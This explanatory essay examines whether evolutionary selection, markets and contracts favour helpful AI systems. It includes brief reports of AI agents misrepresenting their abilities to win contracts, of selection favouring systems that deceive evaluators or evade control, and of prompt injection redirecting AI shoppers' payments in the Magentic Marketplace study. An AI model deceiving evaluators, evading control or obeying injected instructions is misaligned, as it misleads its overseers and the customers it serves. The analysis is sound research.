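*p* ln[*h* + *fs* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *s*)] + (1 − *p*) ln[*m*(1 − *cf*)]

and the type with the highest rate eventually outnumbers the rest.

The underlying framework is the binary-choice model. *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* (Brennan and Lo, 2012) used it to explain why people's decisions often look random or irrational. As in the earlier coin-tossing example, a type can protect itself against a shared risk by dividing its members between two actions. Selection can favour this split even when one action has the higher average payoff.

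For example, suppose failures have a probability of 0.02 per generation, helping uses 5 per cent of an instance's resources, and people target their help with 90 per cent accuracy. Instances cannot repair themselves, and self-directed ones leave 1.5 successors in normal times.

| Share of helpful behaviour | Growth factor after a failure | Growth factor in a normal generation | Average | Long-run growth factor |
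|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.100 | 1.500 | 1.472 | 1.421 |
| 28% | 0.324 | 1.479 | 1.456 | 1.435 |
| 100% | 0.900 | 1.425 | 1.415 | 1.412 |

The type that never helps has the most successors on average, but the type that helps 28 per cent of the time wins in the long run. A failure cuts the type that never helps to a tenth of its size, but cuts the other only to about a third.

This advantage exists only because people treat helpful instances differently. Suppose instead that helpful AI systems keep the power grid running, which raises the growth of every type by 10 per cent. Self-directed types then multiply by 1.1 times their previous factor, and a type that always helps multiplies by 1.1 × 0.95 times that same factor. Helpers still lose 5 per cent relative to the others in every normal generation. AI as a whole may do better when people do well, but a type cannot gain on its rivals by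 providing a benefit that they all share, which Butler's conjecture leaves out.

### How much helpful behaviour does selection favour?

Lo and Zhao also allow people to reward instances in normal generations, with extra data, hardware or money worth a fraction *B* of a self-directed instance's normal output. People target these rewards with the same accuracy *s*. Let *r* = 2*s* − 1, which is 0 if people choose at random and 1 if they never make a mistake. Theorem 1 gives the favoured share of helpful behaviour, as long as people have some capacity to restore AI:

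- If *s* = 1/2, the favoured share is zero.
- If *s* is above 1/2 and *rB* ≥ *c*, the favoured share is 100 per cent.
- If *s* is above 1/2 and *rB* < *c*, the favoured share is *p*(1 + (1 − *s*)*B*)/(*c* − *rB*) − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *h*)/*r*, or the nearest value between 0 and 1 if this falls outside that range.

Without rewards, the formula simplifies to

*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *h*)/*r*

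In the example, *p*/*c*, the value of helping as insurance against failures, is 0.02/0.05 = 0.4. The other term, 0.98 × 0.1/0.8 or about 0.12, is subtracted because people mistakenly restore some self-directed instances, which get the protection without helping. The favoured share is the difference, about 0.28. It would be zero if people's accuracy fell below about 78 per cent.

More reliable AI would also weaken this incentive, because there would be less to insure against. Halving the probability of failure to 0.01 cuts the favoured share to about 8 per cent.

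Rewards can have a much larger effect than restoration. In the example, a reward worth 6.25 per cent of normal output covers the whole cost of helping, since 0.8 × 0.0625 = 0.05. With the insurance value added, about 4 per cent is enough for selection to favour full helpfulness. Customers who pay slightly more for helpful systems could therefore achieve more than people who wait for a failure and then choose what to restore. This gives some support to Cowen's optimism about AI systems that people choose, provided that people reward systems that benefit them rather than ones that merely please them.

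The condition *rB* ≥ *c* resembles Hamilton's rule, which W. D. Hamilton published in 1964. Under that rule, a gene for helping relatives spreads if relatedness times the benefit to the recipient exceeds the cost to the helper. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so such a gene spreads if it leads an animal to give up one offspring so that a full sibling can raise more than two extra. Lo and Zhao compare targeting accuracy to relatedness, but the mechanisms differ. In Hamilton's rule, help goes to relatives who may carry the same gene, whereas people in this model return the favour to the helper itself, which is closer to reciprocity.

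### What happens when AI can repair itself?

Self-repair reduces the value of human help, and it can remove AI's incentive to help people even when it is worth less than a human restoration. In the example without rewards, if self-repair is worth 20% as much as a human restoration, the favoured share of helpful behaviour falls from about 0.28 to about 0.03. The share is zero when self-repair is worth more than about 23% as much. If people never made mistakes, the share would reach zero at about 41%.

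These figures assume that self-repair requires no resources. In another version, a type can divert some of its resources to developing it. Helping takes 5 per cent of an instance's resources and brings an extra 0.8 of a restoration after a failure, or 0.16 for every 1 per cent of resources. If putting 1 per cent into self-repair produces more than 0.16, selection favours types that invest in self-repair and never help. If it produces less, selection favours types that help and don't invest. The favoured type uses about 1.4 per cent of its resources for protection on either side of this threshold, but people receive those resources only when selection favours helping. A small technical advance in self-repair could therefore shift selection from types that help to types that never do.

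AI systems can also come to depend less on people without getting better at self-repair. If people can restore only a fixed total amount of AI, each instance gets less help as the AI population grows. If self-repair starts at 2 per cent of human capacity per instance, the favoured share reaches zero once the AI population has grown about elevenfold. The loss of helpfulness becomes permanent if AI can keep growing without human help; otherwise, failures may shrink the population enough for helpfulness to return.

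Whether this dilution would happen depends on the kind of repair. Replacing burnt-out hardware takes more work for a larger population, but one software patch can fix any number of copies. Lo and Zhao assume the first kind when they analyse dilution and the second when they analyse how human numbers affect AI.

### Who would do the checking?

Accurate targeting takes effort, because someone has to find out which AI systems are helpful. Lo and Zhao divide people into those who target their help and those who help indiscriminately. If everyone enjoys the resulting benefits equally, targeting is a public good. Those who target make this effort but benefit no more than those who don't, so selection among people eliminates them, and helpful AI then disappears too.

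Targeting can survive if the people who do it keep part of the benefit, but it needs a critical mass. In the example, suppose people who target are 90 per cent accurate and the rest choose at random. At least 69 per cent of people must target before selection favours any helpful behaviour, and an even larger share must do so before people gain more from targeting than they lose by it. Above the critical mass, more targeting produces more helpful AI, which makes targeting more worthwhile, but below it both decline. The critical mass falls as AI becomes more important in people's lives, so the result can depend on whether targeting dies out before AI becomes important enough to sustain it.

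This problem seems real, but it is probably easier to solve than the model implies. In the model, targeting is an inherited trait, and non-targeters prevail by having more descendants. But societies often pay for public goods through taxes and professional bodies, as they do with food inspection. An inspectorate could publish its findings so that everyone could target their help with little effort. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that institutions and collective decisions could change the result.

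### Is the favoured amount enough?

Helpful behaviour may persist without being common enough for people to survive. In Lo and Zhao's model, the growth rate of the human population is

*g* + *E*(*fk* − (1 − *f*)*d*)

where *g* is the growth rate without AI, *k* is the benefit from helpful AI activity, and *d* is the harm from self-directed activity. The multiplier *E* increases with the amount of AI per person. If it can increase without limit, AI activity must do more good than harm for people to survive in the long run, which requires a helpful share above *d*/(*k* + *d*).

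If helpful activity does twice as much good as self-directed activity does harm, the required share of helpful activity is one third, so the 28 per cent in the example is too low. If AI also has a capacity for self-repair equal to 1 per cent of human capacity, the share that selection favours falls to about 27 per cent, and AI can outgrow people without their help. The human population then shrinks to zero, even though selection still favours some helpful behaviour. To prevent this, people would have to raise their targeting accuracy from 90 to about 95 per cent.

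If AI cannot repair itself, the human population cannot shrink to zero, provided that *E* has an upper limit and that human capacity to restore AI falls to zero as the human population does. As people decline in number, they restore less AI after each failure, so the AI population shrinks and does less harm. AI's dependence on people therefore protects them in the same way as in the Lotka–Volterra example, even without enough helpful behaviour. However, both populations could still collapse repeatedly.

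With self-repair, the result can depend on chance. Lo and Zhao simulated a case where the favoured share starts below the required 32 per cent but rises if the human population grows, because more people can restore more AI. In one run, five failures in the first human generation slowed AI's growth long enough for the favoured share to pass 32 per cent, and the human population then kept growing. In another run with the same starting conditions but only one early failure, AI grew faster and the human population declined towards zero. The favoured share passed 32 per cent within ten human generations in 52 per cent of 1,000 runs.

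People can also influence selection by restricting which systems developers may deploy and copy. Lo and Zhao find that if people sometimes misjudge systems, penalties work only within a limited range of strengths, because weak penalties leave self-direction profitable and very strong ones can favour systems that seem compliant or avoid control over systems that actually help. This agrees with Harris's result that selection favours deception when deceiving evaluators brings more computing power. Even if control produces a helpful population, it becomes less helpful once control ends, unless people continue to favour helpful systems in other ways.

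### How much depends on the assumptions?

The 28 per cent result requires instances of the same type to act independently. If they all make the same choice in each generation, a type can no longer spread its risk, and selection favours either always helping or never helping. In the example, it favours never helping, because a type that never helps grows by a factor of 1.421 per generation and one that always helps grows by a factor of 1.412 (see the table of growth factors). The favoured share therefore falls from 28 per cent to zero. If people's accuracy rises above about 92.5 per cent, the favoured share becomes 100 per cent.

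Copies of one model often make the same choice in the same situation, which suggests that treating their choices as independent is a strong assumption. But copies also face different situations, so a model with a fixed policy of helping in only some of them would produce a mix of behaviour without any randomness. Real populations probably lie between fully independent choices and identical ones.

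The human growth equation is a weaker part of the model. Lo and Zhao call it a reduced form, because it states the effect of AI on human numbers without deriving that effect from production, consumption or resource use. The required share of one third follows directly from the assumption that help does twice as much good as self-direction does harm. Human numbers are also a poor measure of benefit, since birth rates have fallen in many countries as living standards rose. Theorem 1 and the results on self-repair do not use this equation, so they hold even if it is wrong.

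None of the parameters comes from data. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations from ranges they considered illustrative, with no rewards, no self-repair, and no upper limit on AI's influence. Selection favoured some helpful behaviour in 7.9 per cent of the combinations and enough to meet the required share in 2.4 per cent. Adding a reward worth 20 per cent of normal output increased the proportion that met the required share to 36.4 per cent. Lo and Zhao emphasise that these percentages describe the chosen ranges and are not probabilities of human survival.

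The probability of failure is especially uncertain because there is no record of failures as severe as those in the model. In the model, an AI instance that cannot repair itself leaves no successors after a failure unless people restore it. After an ordinary outage, an operator usually restores the whole service without checking which copies have been helpful. Targeting accuracy during restoration may then be close to one half, and at one half restoration does not favour helpful behaviour. This is another reason to think everyday rewards matter more than restoration for current AI systems.

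Most of the results also assume that the favoured type has already taken over. In the example, the 28 per cent type grows only about 0.97 per cent per generation relative to the type that never helps. If it starts a hundredth as common, it needs on average about 475 generations to catch up, or about 119 years at one generation every three months. The parameters would almost certainly change before then.

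Finally, the result depends on how long a generation lasts, because *p* and *c* are both measured per cycle. If the 2 per cent probability of failure is for a yearly cycle, switching to a quarterly cycle lowers the probability per cycle to about 0.5 per cent. If helping still takes 5 per cent of an instance's resources per cycle, the favoured share drops from 28 per cent to zero. If helping takes only about a quarter of that per cycle, the favoured share is still about 27 per cent. A researcher applying the model to a faster AI industry would therefore need to know whether helpful systems sacrifice the same fraction of their growth in each release cycle or in each year.

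## Does market competition select the AI systems that serve buyers best?

In practice, most of the everyday rewards in Lo and Zhao's model would be sales. Economists have long argued that competition moves money towards the firms and traders that perform best, an idea that Lawrence Blume and David Easley of Cornell University named the market selection hypothesis. "Best" here means best at accumulating wealth, and even in that sense the hypothesis holds only under strict conditions, so it gives only limited reason to hope that competition will favour good AI systems.

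### How profits become market share

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, proposed that economists could predict which firms would survive without assuming that managers know how to maximise profits. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an observer might call them far-sighted when they were just lucky. Similarly, only profitable firms survive, regardless of how their managers make decisions.

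Alchian argued that to survive, a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, which may all be bad. He also warned against inferring skill from survival. If a million pairs of people tossed coins all day, each pair stopping when the loser of the first toss caught up, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. Similarly, an AI trading system's long winning record is weak evidence of skill without knowing how many systems started.

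In 1953, Milton Friedman made the stronger claim that, because of natural selection, economists can treat surviving firms as if they maximised profits. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) points out that selection can only favour behaviour that some firm already has. It also recounts Tjalling Koopmans's objection that economists who rely on a selection process should model it instead of assuming its result.

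Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter compared a firm's routines, meaning its settled ways of producing, pricing and investing, to genes in their 1982 book *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*. Routines outlast individual employees and become more common when the firms that use them grow. An AI developer's routines would include how it trains, tests and prices its models.

In the simplest version, firms pay for growth out of their own profits. Suppose firm *i* earns profit at a rate *r*ᵢ on its capital (its chips, for example) and reinvests a fraction *b*ᵢ of it. Its capital then grows at the rate *b*ᵢ*r*ᵢ, which serves as its fitness, so its share *x*ᵢ of all capital follows the replicator equation:

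d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ(*b*ᵢ*r*ᵢ − *φ*)

As before, *φ* is the average growth rate. If all firms sell the same amount per unit of capital, *x*ᵢ is also firm *i*'s market share.

A less profitable firm can outgrow a more profitable one by reinvesting more of its profit. A firm that earns 20 per cent a year on its capital and reinvests half of it grows at 10 per cent, while one that earns 15 per cent and reinvests everything grows at 15 per cent. If they start with equal capital, the less profitable firm has about 62 per cent of their combined capital after ten years.

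Nelson and Winter's model selects for profit maximisers, but it holds prices fixed and gives every firm the same technology, so one way of operating is always the fittest. When prices respond to what firms do, the fittest way of operating can change as firms grow. In 2002, Blume and Easley showed that market shares may then never stabilise, and that inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones. Random profits cause another problem, which Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner analysed in 1999. A firm that maximises the expected value of its dividends pays out everything above a certain reserve, and a run of losses eventually exhausts that reserve.

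### A bet between two automated traders

Betting markets allow a more exact test, because a trader's quality can be defined as the accuracy of its beliefs. Suppose two automated traders start with $100 each and bet repeatedly on an event that happens 60 per cent of the time. The accurate trader believes the probability is 0.6, so it puts 60 per cent of its money on the event and 40 per cent against it. The other believes the probability is 0.5 and splits its money evenly. After each round, the traders divide the whole pool in proportion to how much each staked on the outcome that occurred.

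In the first round, $110 of the $200 is on the event and $90 is against it. If the event happens, the accurate trader receives 60/110 of the pool, or about $109, and the other about $91. If it doesn't, they receive about $89 and $111. The ratio of the accurate trader's wealth to the other's is therefore multiplied by 1.2 when the event happens and by 0.8 when it doesn't. The same is true in every later round, because both traders face the same prices, which cancel out. The average change in the logarithm of the ratio is

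0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8 ≈ 0.020

per round. Over 100 rounds this comes to about 2.01, which is a 7.5-fold gain. The 0.020 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probability and the less accurate belief, the same quantity that Lo and Zhao call growth regret. Luck still matters: about 18 per cent of the time, the accurate trader is behind after 100 rounds. After 1,000 rounds, this happens less than once in a thousand times.

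The market's implied probability is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. It starts at 0.55, reaches about 0.59 after 100 typical rounds, and approaches 0.6. The market becomes more accurate even though neither trader learns anything.

The Kelly rule, which divides a trader's money in proportion to the probabilities, maximises the long-run growth rate of its wealth. Suppose a small third trader also believes the event has a probability of 0.6, and the implied probability is still 0.55. To maximise its expected profit, it would put everything on the event. Its wealth would then rise by an average of 9 per cent per round, compared with 1 per cent under the Kelly rule. But it would have a 40 per cent chance of losing everything in each round, and less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting ten rounds.

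Blume and Easley published the first formal results for markets like this in 1992. *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000) summarises their finding that if all traders save in the same way, those who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth end up with all of it. If nobody does this, the most prosperous traders may not be the most accurate, because knowledge helps traders only if it improves their bets. For example, a trader that knows the probability of an event is 0.6 but puts 80 per cent of its money on it, and the rest against it, falls behind a trader that splits its money evenly by about 0.085 in log wealth per round.

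### When the less accurate trader survives

In later work, traders also choose how much to save. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows that in complete markets, where traders can bet for or against any outcome, who survives depends only on traders' beliefs and discount factors. A discount factor is the weight a trader gives to the next round's consumption relative to this round's. With logarithmic utility, a common type of preferences, a trader with a discount factor of 0.95 spends 5 per cent of its wealth each round and bets the rest.

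*Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) defines a trader's survival index as the logarithm of its discount factor minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the truth and its beliefs. A trader whose index is below the market's highest eventually loses its entire share. Suppose the accurate trader in the example has a discount factor of 0.95 and the other 0.98.

| Trader's belief | Discount factor | Log of discount factor | Divergence from the truth | Survival index |
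|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (accurate) | 0.95 | −0.051 | 0 | −0.051 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | −0.020 | 0.020 | −0.040 |

The less accurate trader survives. The accurate trader's relative wealth shrinks by about 1.1 per cent per round, falling to a third of its starting value after 100 rounds, and the market's implied probability drifts towards the wrong value of 0.5. To survive, the accurate trader would need a discount factor above about 0.96. An automated trader doesn't consume anything, but its owner may withdraw money, which has the same effect. The owner's patience can therefore matter more than the quality of the system's forecasts.

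Real trading systems also learn. *Learning in Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) compares two kinds of learner that both try to maximise the growth of their wealth. A Bayesian learner starts with a set of possible probabilities for the event and updates how plausible it finds each one. A no-regret learner adjusts its bets so that its regret per round becomes negligible, where regret is its shortfall in log wealth against the best fixed strategy in hindsight.

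A trader can learn the truth and still not survive, because survival requires its regret to stay within a constant of every competitor's. In the betting example, a trader that starts with no idea of the probability and estimates it from past rounds will eventually get it right. But its wealth relative to a rival that knew the probability from the start roughly halves each time the number of rounds quadruples. A Bayesian that starts with a short list of possibilities, including the truth, learns fast enough to survive against that rival.

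If nothing on the list is exactly right, the Bayesian loses a steady amount per round, and any no-regret learner eventually drives it out of the market. For instance, a trader that considers only 0.5 and 0.65 will settle on 0.65 and then lose about 0.005 in log wealth per round. This suggests that a specialised AI system will beat a flexible one if its built-in assumptions are exactly right, but lose to it in the long run if they are slightly wrong. How likely the assumptions are to be right depends on how well the system's designers understand the market.

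### What the theorems need

The conclusion that accurate traders prevail requires complete markets, equal discount factors, and total wealth that neither grows nor shrinks without limit. None of these conditions describes the AI industry very well.

If markets are incomplete, a well-informed trader may be unable to bet against a mistaken one. Blume and Easley construct an example, which they admit is contrived, with a single asset that doubles investors' money each period. One trader knows this and reinvests a quarter of its wealth. Another wrongly expects the asset to triple its money, so it reinvests three eighths. Both earn the same return, but the ratio of the optimist's wealth to the accurate trader's grows by half each period. If they start out equal, the accurate trader has less than 2 per cent of their combined wealth after ten periods. With a wider range of assets, the accurate trader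 could have profited from the optimist's mistake. Product markets are incomplete in a similar way, because someone who discovers a hidden flaw in a popular AI model usually has no simple way to bet against it.

If the economy grows without limit, survival also depends on how much traders mind uneven consumption over time. Those who mind it less save more when they expect to be richer later. In the betting example with equal discount factors, suppose the accurate trader has logarithmic utility and the less accurate one values an amount *c* at √*c*. Blume and Easley's formula then adds half the economy's growth rate to the less accurate trader's survival index. If total wealth grows by 5 per cent per round, this adds 0.025, more than the 0.020 the trader loses through its beliefs.

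Even when selection works as the theorems describe, the market as a whole can become less accurate. Suppose an event's true probability is 0.6, and two traders with equal starting wealth believe it is 0.5 and 0.7. The market's implied probability is initially correct, at 0.6. But the belief of 0.5 has a slightly smaller divergence from the truth (0.020 compared with 0.023), so the trader who holds it eventually gains almost all the wealth, and the implied probability falls toward 0.5. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* describes this problem and studies when the crowd stays accurate if some traders learn from the market consensus. A market that settled on a single AI forecaster might similarly lose the benefit of forecasters whose errors cancel out.

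### Noise traders

Noise traders trade on worthless information as if it were useful. Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann argued in two papers, in 1990 and 1991, that such traders could persist. In the 1990 model, noise traders earn higher expected returns than rational traders by taking more risk, but the number of noise traders is fixed in advance, so the model can't show whether they would survive. In the 1991 paper, De Long and his coauthors argued that overconfident traders can come to dominate a market. Blume and Easley object that trading does not affect prices in that model, so rational traders cannot profit from the others' mistakes.

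They also think the 1991 argument misuses the law of large numbers. If infinitely many reckless traders, like the one that put everything on the event, each bet on a separate event, their total wealth grows by 9 per cent per round forever, because a tiny lucky minority becomes enormously rich. In a crowd of 1,000, however, fewer than one trader on average is left after 14 rounds. The infinite crowd is a mathematical convenience that gives the wrong answer about any real market.

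The objection seems right for a fixed group of traders. But if 100 new reckless traders arrive every round, the market always has about 250 of them, even though each is soon ruined. Launching another copy of an AI trader is cheap, so new bad traders could keep replacing the ones that selection removes and affect prices indefinitely.

### What selection acts on in AI markets

The betting traders own their wealth, and they drop out of the market if they lose it. An AI system usually owns nothing, so a modeller has to decide whose wealth is at stake. If the two automated traders run on the same language model with different instructions, the market selects between the instructions, while the model's developer collects fees from both. If a large company owns both traders, profits from one may pay for the other's losses, so the market puts pressure only on the company as a whole.

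In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, bankruptcy removed only a system prompt. When a real company that uses an AI model fails, its prompts and routines may disappear, but the model remains available to everyone else. Even if the model's developer fails, another company can buy the weights, and if the developer has published them, anyone can keep using them. A model that bankrupts its users could therefore stay common as long as new users keep trying it.

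A model of reinvestment also needs to specify whether the owner uses revenue to buy more compute. The owner may instead take the profits as dividends or spend them on advertising, or may be unable to get more chips. Each of these lowers *b*ᵢ in the equation for market shares. More compute also doesn't always mean more copies, as the example of Large and Small showed.

Outside funding can suspend selection by profit. A firm that loses 10 per cent of its capital each year, while investors add 40 per cent, grows faster than a firm that earns 15 per cent and reinvests it all. Friedman allowed for this when he wrote that an unprofitable business "can be kept in existence only by the addition of resources from the outside". Blume and Easley note that if some investors have mistaken expectations, what happens to the firms they fund depends on what happens to those investors. For AI developers that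 rely on investors, fitness over the next few years may be the ability to raise money, which depends partly on what investors believe about the distant future.

### Profit, buyers and everyone else

Traders in the betting market lose their own money when they are wrong. When a firm sells a bad AI system, much of the harm falls on the buyer, and some may fall on other people. Suppose three AI systems write sales emails for small businesses, and each charges $6 per job. The careful system costs its maker $4 per job and earns the buyer $10. The flashy one costs $2 and seems to earn the buyer $11, but really earns $5. The spammer costs $3 and earns the buyer $12, but wastes $10 worth of other people's time.

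| System | Maker's profit | Buyer's gain | Effect on others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Flashy | 4 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| Spammer | 3 | 6 | −10 | −1 |

If all three makers need the same capital per job and reinvest the same fraction of their profits, the flashy system takes over, although it is the only one that leaves buyers worse off. If buyers could see what each system earns them, they would stop using the flashy one. The spammer, which serves buyers best, would then take over. The careful system takes over only if buyers can judge the results and the spammer's maker has to pay for the harm to others, which would turn that maker's $3 profit into a $7 loss.

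As in Ely and Szentes's model, much depends on what buyers can observe. The survival theorems don't address this because they don't include customers. Giving buyers better information doesn't protect third parties, who have no part in the sale.

### What wins sales between AI agents

Buyers may soon delegate their choices to AI agents as well, and the agents' buying habits would then determine which sellers prosper. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a simulated market built at Microsoft. AI assistants shopped for customers, and other AI agents represented businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The customer's assistant had to search for businesses, ask them questions, compare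 proposals and pay.

A purchase satisfied a customer only if it included everything the customer had asked for. Welfare was the value of satisfied requests minus the prices paid. When assistants received the three best-matching businesses, some models came close to the best possible result. Assistants did worse when they had to search for businesses themselves, but the leading commercial models still did better than a rule that picked the cheapest business with the right menu and ignored the extras.

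Giving assistants more options made them choose worse. When the number of restaurants in the search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' welfare fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, by 44 per cent with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and by 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many appeared in the results.

The assistants also strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which won between 60 and 100 per cent of the time. Third proposals rarely won. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed over quality. The effect was mildest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, but even then first proposals won 60 per cent of the time and third proposals 13.3 per cent. At those rates, a business that always came third would have to earn 4.5 times as much per sale to make the same profit as one that always came first.

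This is good evidence that speed matters but weaker evidence that quality doesn't, because the competing businesses seem to have been identical. If so, the customer lost nothing by accepting the first offer. A test in which later offers were better by varying amounts would show how much better they must be to overcome the advantage of being first.

Some businesses also tried to manipulate the assistants, for example with fake awards, invented reviews, or false warnings about competitors. Others used prompt injection, hiding instructions to the AI system in text it would read. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this. With GPT-4o and two smaller open models, prompt injection often redirected every payment to the manipulative business. The profit from a dishonest sales tactic could therefore depend heavily on which model most buyers use. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so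 the results may not apply to current ones.

The experiment involved no selection. Businesses did not reinvest their profits or go bankrupt, and neither side learned from experience, as Bansal and colleagues acknowledge. The results are more like entries in a payoff table, which show what would spread if successful sellers expanded. Selection could also act on the assistants, because customers might switch to assistants that they noticed found better deals. Fast but mediocre sellers would then lose their advantage. But a customer usually sees only the deal the assistant accepted, so a bad assistant is hard to detect.

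Later studies suggest that timing matters in other markets too. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that the first offer in a trading experiment anchored later ones, even those from agents on the other side of the market, who had not yet posted an offer and were free to ignore the first one. *PriceBench* (2026), which tests how AI booking agents weigh price, quality and brand, measures a model's preferences only after the model has shown that it is not just picking the first proposal. *Market-Bench* (2026) moves closer to market selection by tracking the funds of AI retailers, which bid for stock under a strict budget and must use past sales to infer what buyers want.

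Market rules can bring profit closer to what buyers value. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) studies markets in which AI agents bid to answer each prompt and earn more for better answers. The winner pays its own bid, so agents bid less than the job is worth to them, and the best agent may lose. For example, an agent whose answer is worth 10 might bid 6 and lose to an agent that bids 7 and whose answer is worth 8, so 2 in value is lost. In simulations, such losses were often much smaller than the theoretical worst case. The platform can also improve results by adding its own model to increase competition or by excluding weak agents before the bidding.

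These remedies assume that the platform can measure quality. Pilgrim and colleagues cite another 2026 experiment, by Ying and colleagues, in which AI agents bid for contracts and could rewrite their own instructions. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts. A buyer who paid only after checking the work could make false claims unprofitable, if the check was hard to fool.

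## Can a contract make an AI system do what its principal wants?

A buyer who pays only for work that passes a check is using a simple contract. Cowen's suggestion about contracts with AI systems comes from principal-agent theory, which gives precise conditions under which such contracts work. AI systems don't obviously meet those conditions.

Suppose a shop owner (the principal) pays an outside agent to handle complaints. The owner can count how many customers come back, but cannot see how much care the agent takes in each conversation. The count is only rough evidence of care, because some customers leave after careful service and others stay after careless service. This problem is called hidden action, or moral hazard. The agent may also have hidden information, such as how hard the complaints are to resolve, and can use it to ask for more money than the job requires.

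A contract has to satisfy two conditions. The participation constraint requires that the agent expects to do at least as well by accepting the contract as it would from its best alternative, called its outside option. The incentive constraint requires that, given the pay, the agent prefers the effort the principal wants. In *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems* (2025), the principal first finds the cheapest contract that would produce each possible action, then chooses the action that leaves the most profit.

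### The linear contract

In 1987, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed contracts that pay an agent a fixed amount *s* plus a constant share of output (*b*, the bonus rate). Output equals the agent's effort *e* plus random noise with mean zero and variance *σ*². Effort costs the agent *e*²/2, so each extra unit of effort costs more than the last.

A bonus also exposes the agent to luck. If the noise follows a bell curve and the agent has a constant dislike of risk, *r*, this exposure is as bad for the agent as losing *rb*²*σ*²/2 for certain. The contract is then worth

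*s* + *be* − *e*²/2 − *rb*²*σ*²/2

to the agent, which does best by choosing *e* = *b*. If the agent's outside option is worth zero, the principal can lower *s* until the agent is only just willing to accept. The principal then collects the whole surplus, which is

*b* − *b*²/2 − *rb*²*σ*²/2

and is highest when

*b* = 1/(1 + *rσ*²)

With a noise variance of 4 and a risk aversion of 0.5, the best bonus rate is one third. The agent's effort is also one third, and the surplus is one sixth. If the principal could observe effort and require it, effort would be 1 and the surplus would be one half. Of the one-third difference in surplus, 2/9 is lost because the agent works less and 1/9 is spent compensating it for risk. Raising the bonus rate to 1 would restore full effort, but the agent would need so much compensation for risk that the surplus would fall to minus one half.

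If the agent is risk-neutral, *r* is zero and the best bonus rate is 1. The agent pays the principal one half in advance, keeps everything it produces, and works as hard as in the ideal case. In effect, the principal sells the project to the agent. Cowen's claim that people might get the best possible outcome from risk-neutral AI systems rests on this result.

### An agent with no money

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) point out in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that selling the project works only if the agent can afford it. An AI system that owns nothing cannot pay in advance or cover a loss. Economists call this restriction limited liability. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025) states it as a rule that payments always flow from the principal to the agent.

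For example, suppose a project is worth 1 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, and the probability of success equals the agent's effort. The agent is risk-neutral and effort costs the same as before, so the ideal effort is still 1, which gives a surplus of one half. If the agent cannot pay, the principal can only offer a bonus *b* for success. The agent again chooses *e* = *b*, so the principal receives *b*(1 − *b*) on average, which is highest at *b* = 1/2.

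| Agent | Effort | Principal gets | Agent gets | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse, can pay | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Risk-neutral, can pay | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Risk-neutral, cannot pay | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 3/8 |

Limited liability therefore prevents the ideal result even though the agent is risk-neutral. A larger bonus would increase the surplus, but the principal would keep less of it. The agent's 1/8 is an agency rent, a gain beyond what it needed to accept the job.

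### What an AI system may lack

The model assumes that the agent consistently wants the pay. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 23 language models on eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and counting the zeros in a table. Some prompts offered money for each correct answer, but the offers had no detectable effect on accuracy.

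The test could have missed a real effect, because models with adjustable reasoning were already set to high effort, and average accuracy on four of the tasks was at least 90 per cent without any offer. But it would have been odd if the offers had worked, since nobody paid the money and the models could not have spent it.

Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, argues that an incentive must be controlled by the principal, observable by the agent before it acts, dependent on verified results, and usable by the agent. A promise in a prompt does not meet these conditions. In 240 runs with two language models, wording about incentives had no detectable effect on success. A policy that changed the resources the models received raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60 to 100 per cent, at 4.8 times the cost. Su treats such resources as a form of pay, but extra computing power can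 improve an answer without giving the system any reason to try harder, so this result is not evidence that the models were motivated.

The outside option is also unclear. A language model can refuse a task, but not because another employer has made it a better offer. More effort, such as a longer answer, uses more computing power, but someone other than the model normally pays for it. Cowen asked in Marginal Revolution whether AI systems are risk-neutral, which may depend on what they stand to lose. Each of these gaps changes with what the modeller treats as the wage.

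### Training reward as the wage

*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) describes the contract between a person and a language model as an action paired with a reward function. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) also treats the language model as the agent. It includes an entropy term, which stops the language model from always giving the highest-scoring answer. The term works a little like a cost of effort, because it makes the language model respond only partly to the reward.

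An employer has to work with a worker's existing preferences, whereas training changes an AI system until it tends to do what earns reward. The system does not need a reason to accept the terms, so the participation constraint does not apply. In this respect, training is more like selecting among behaviours than offering pay.

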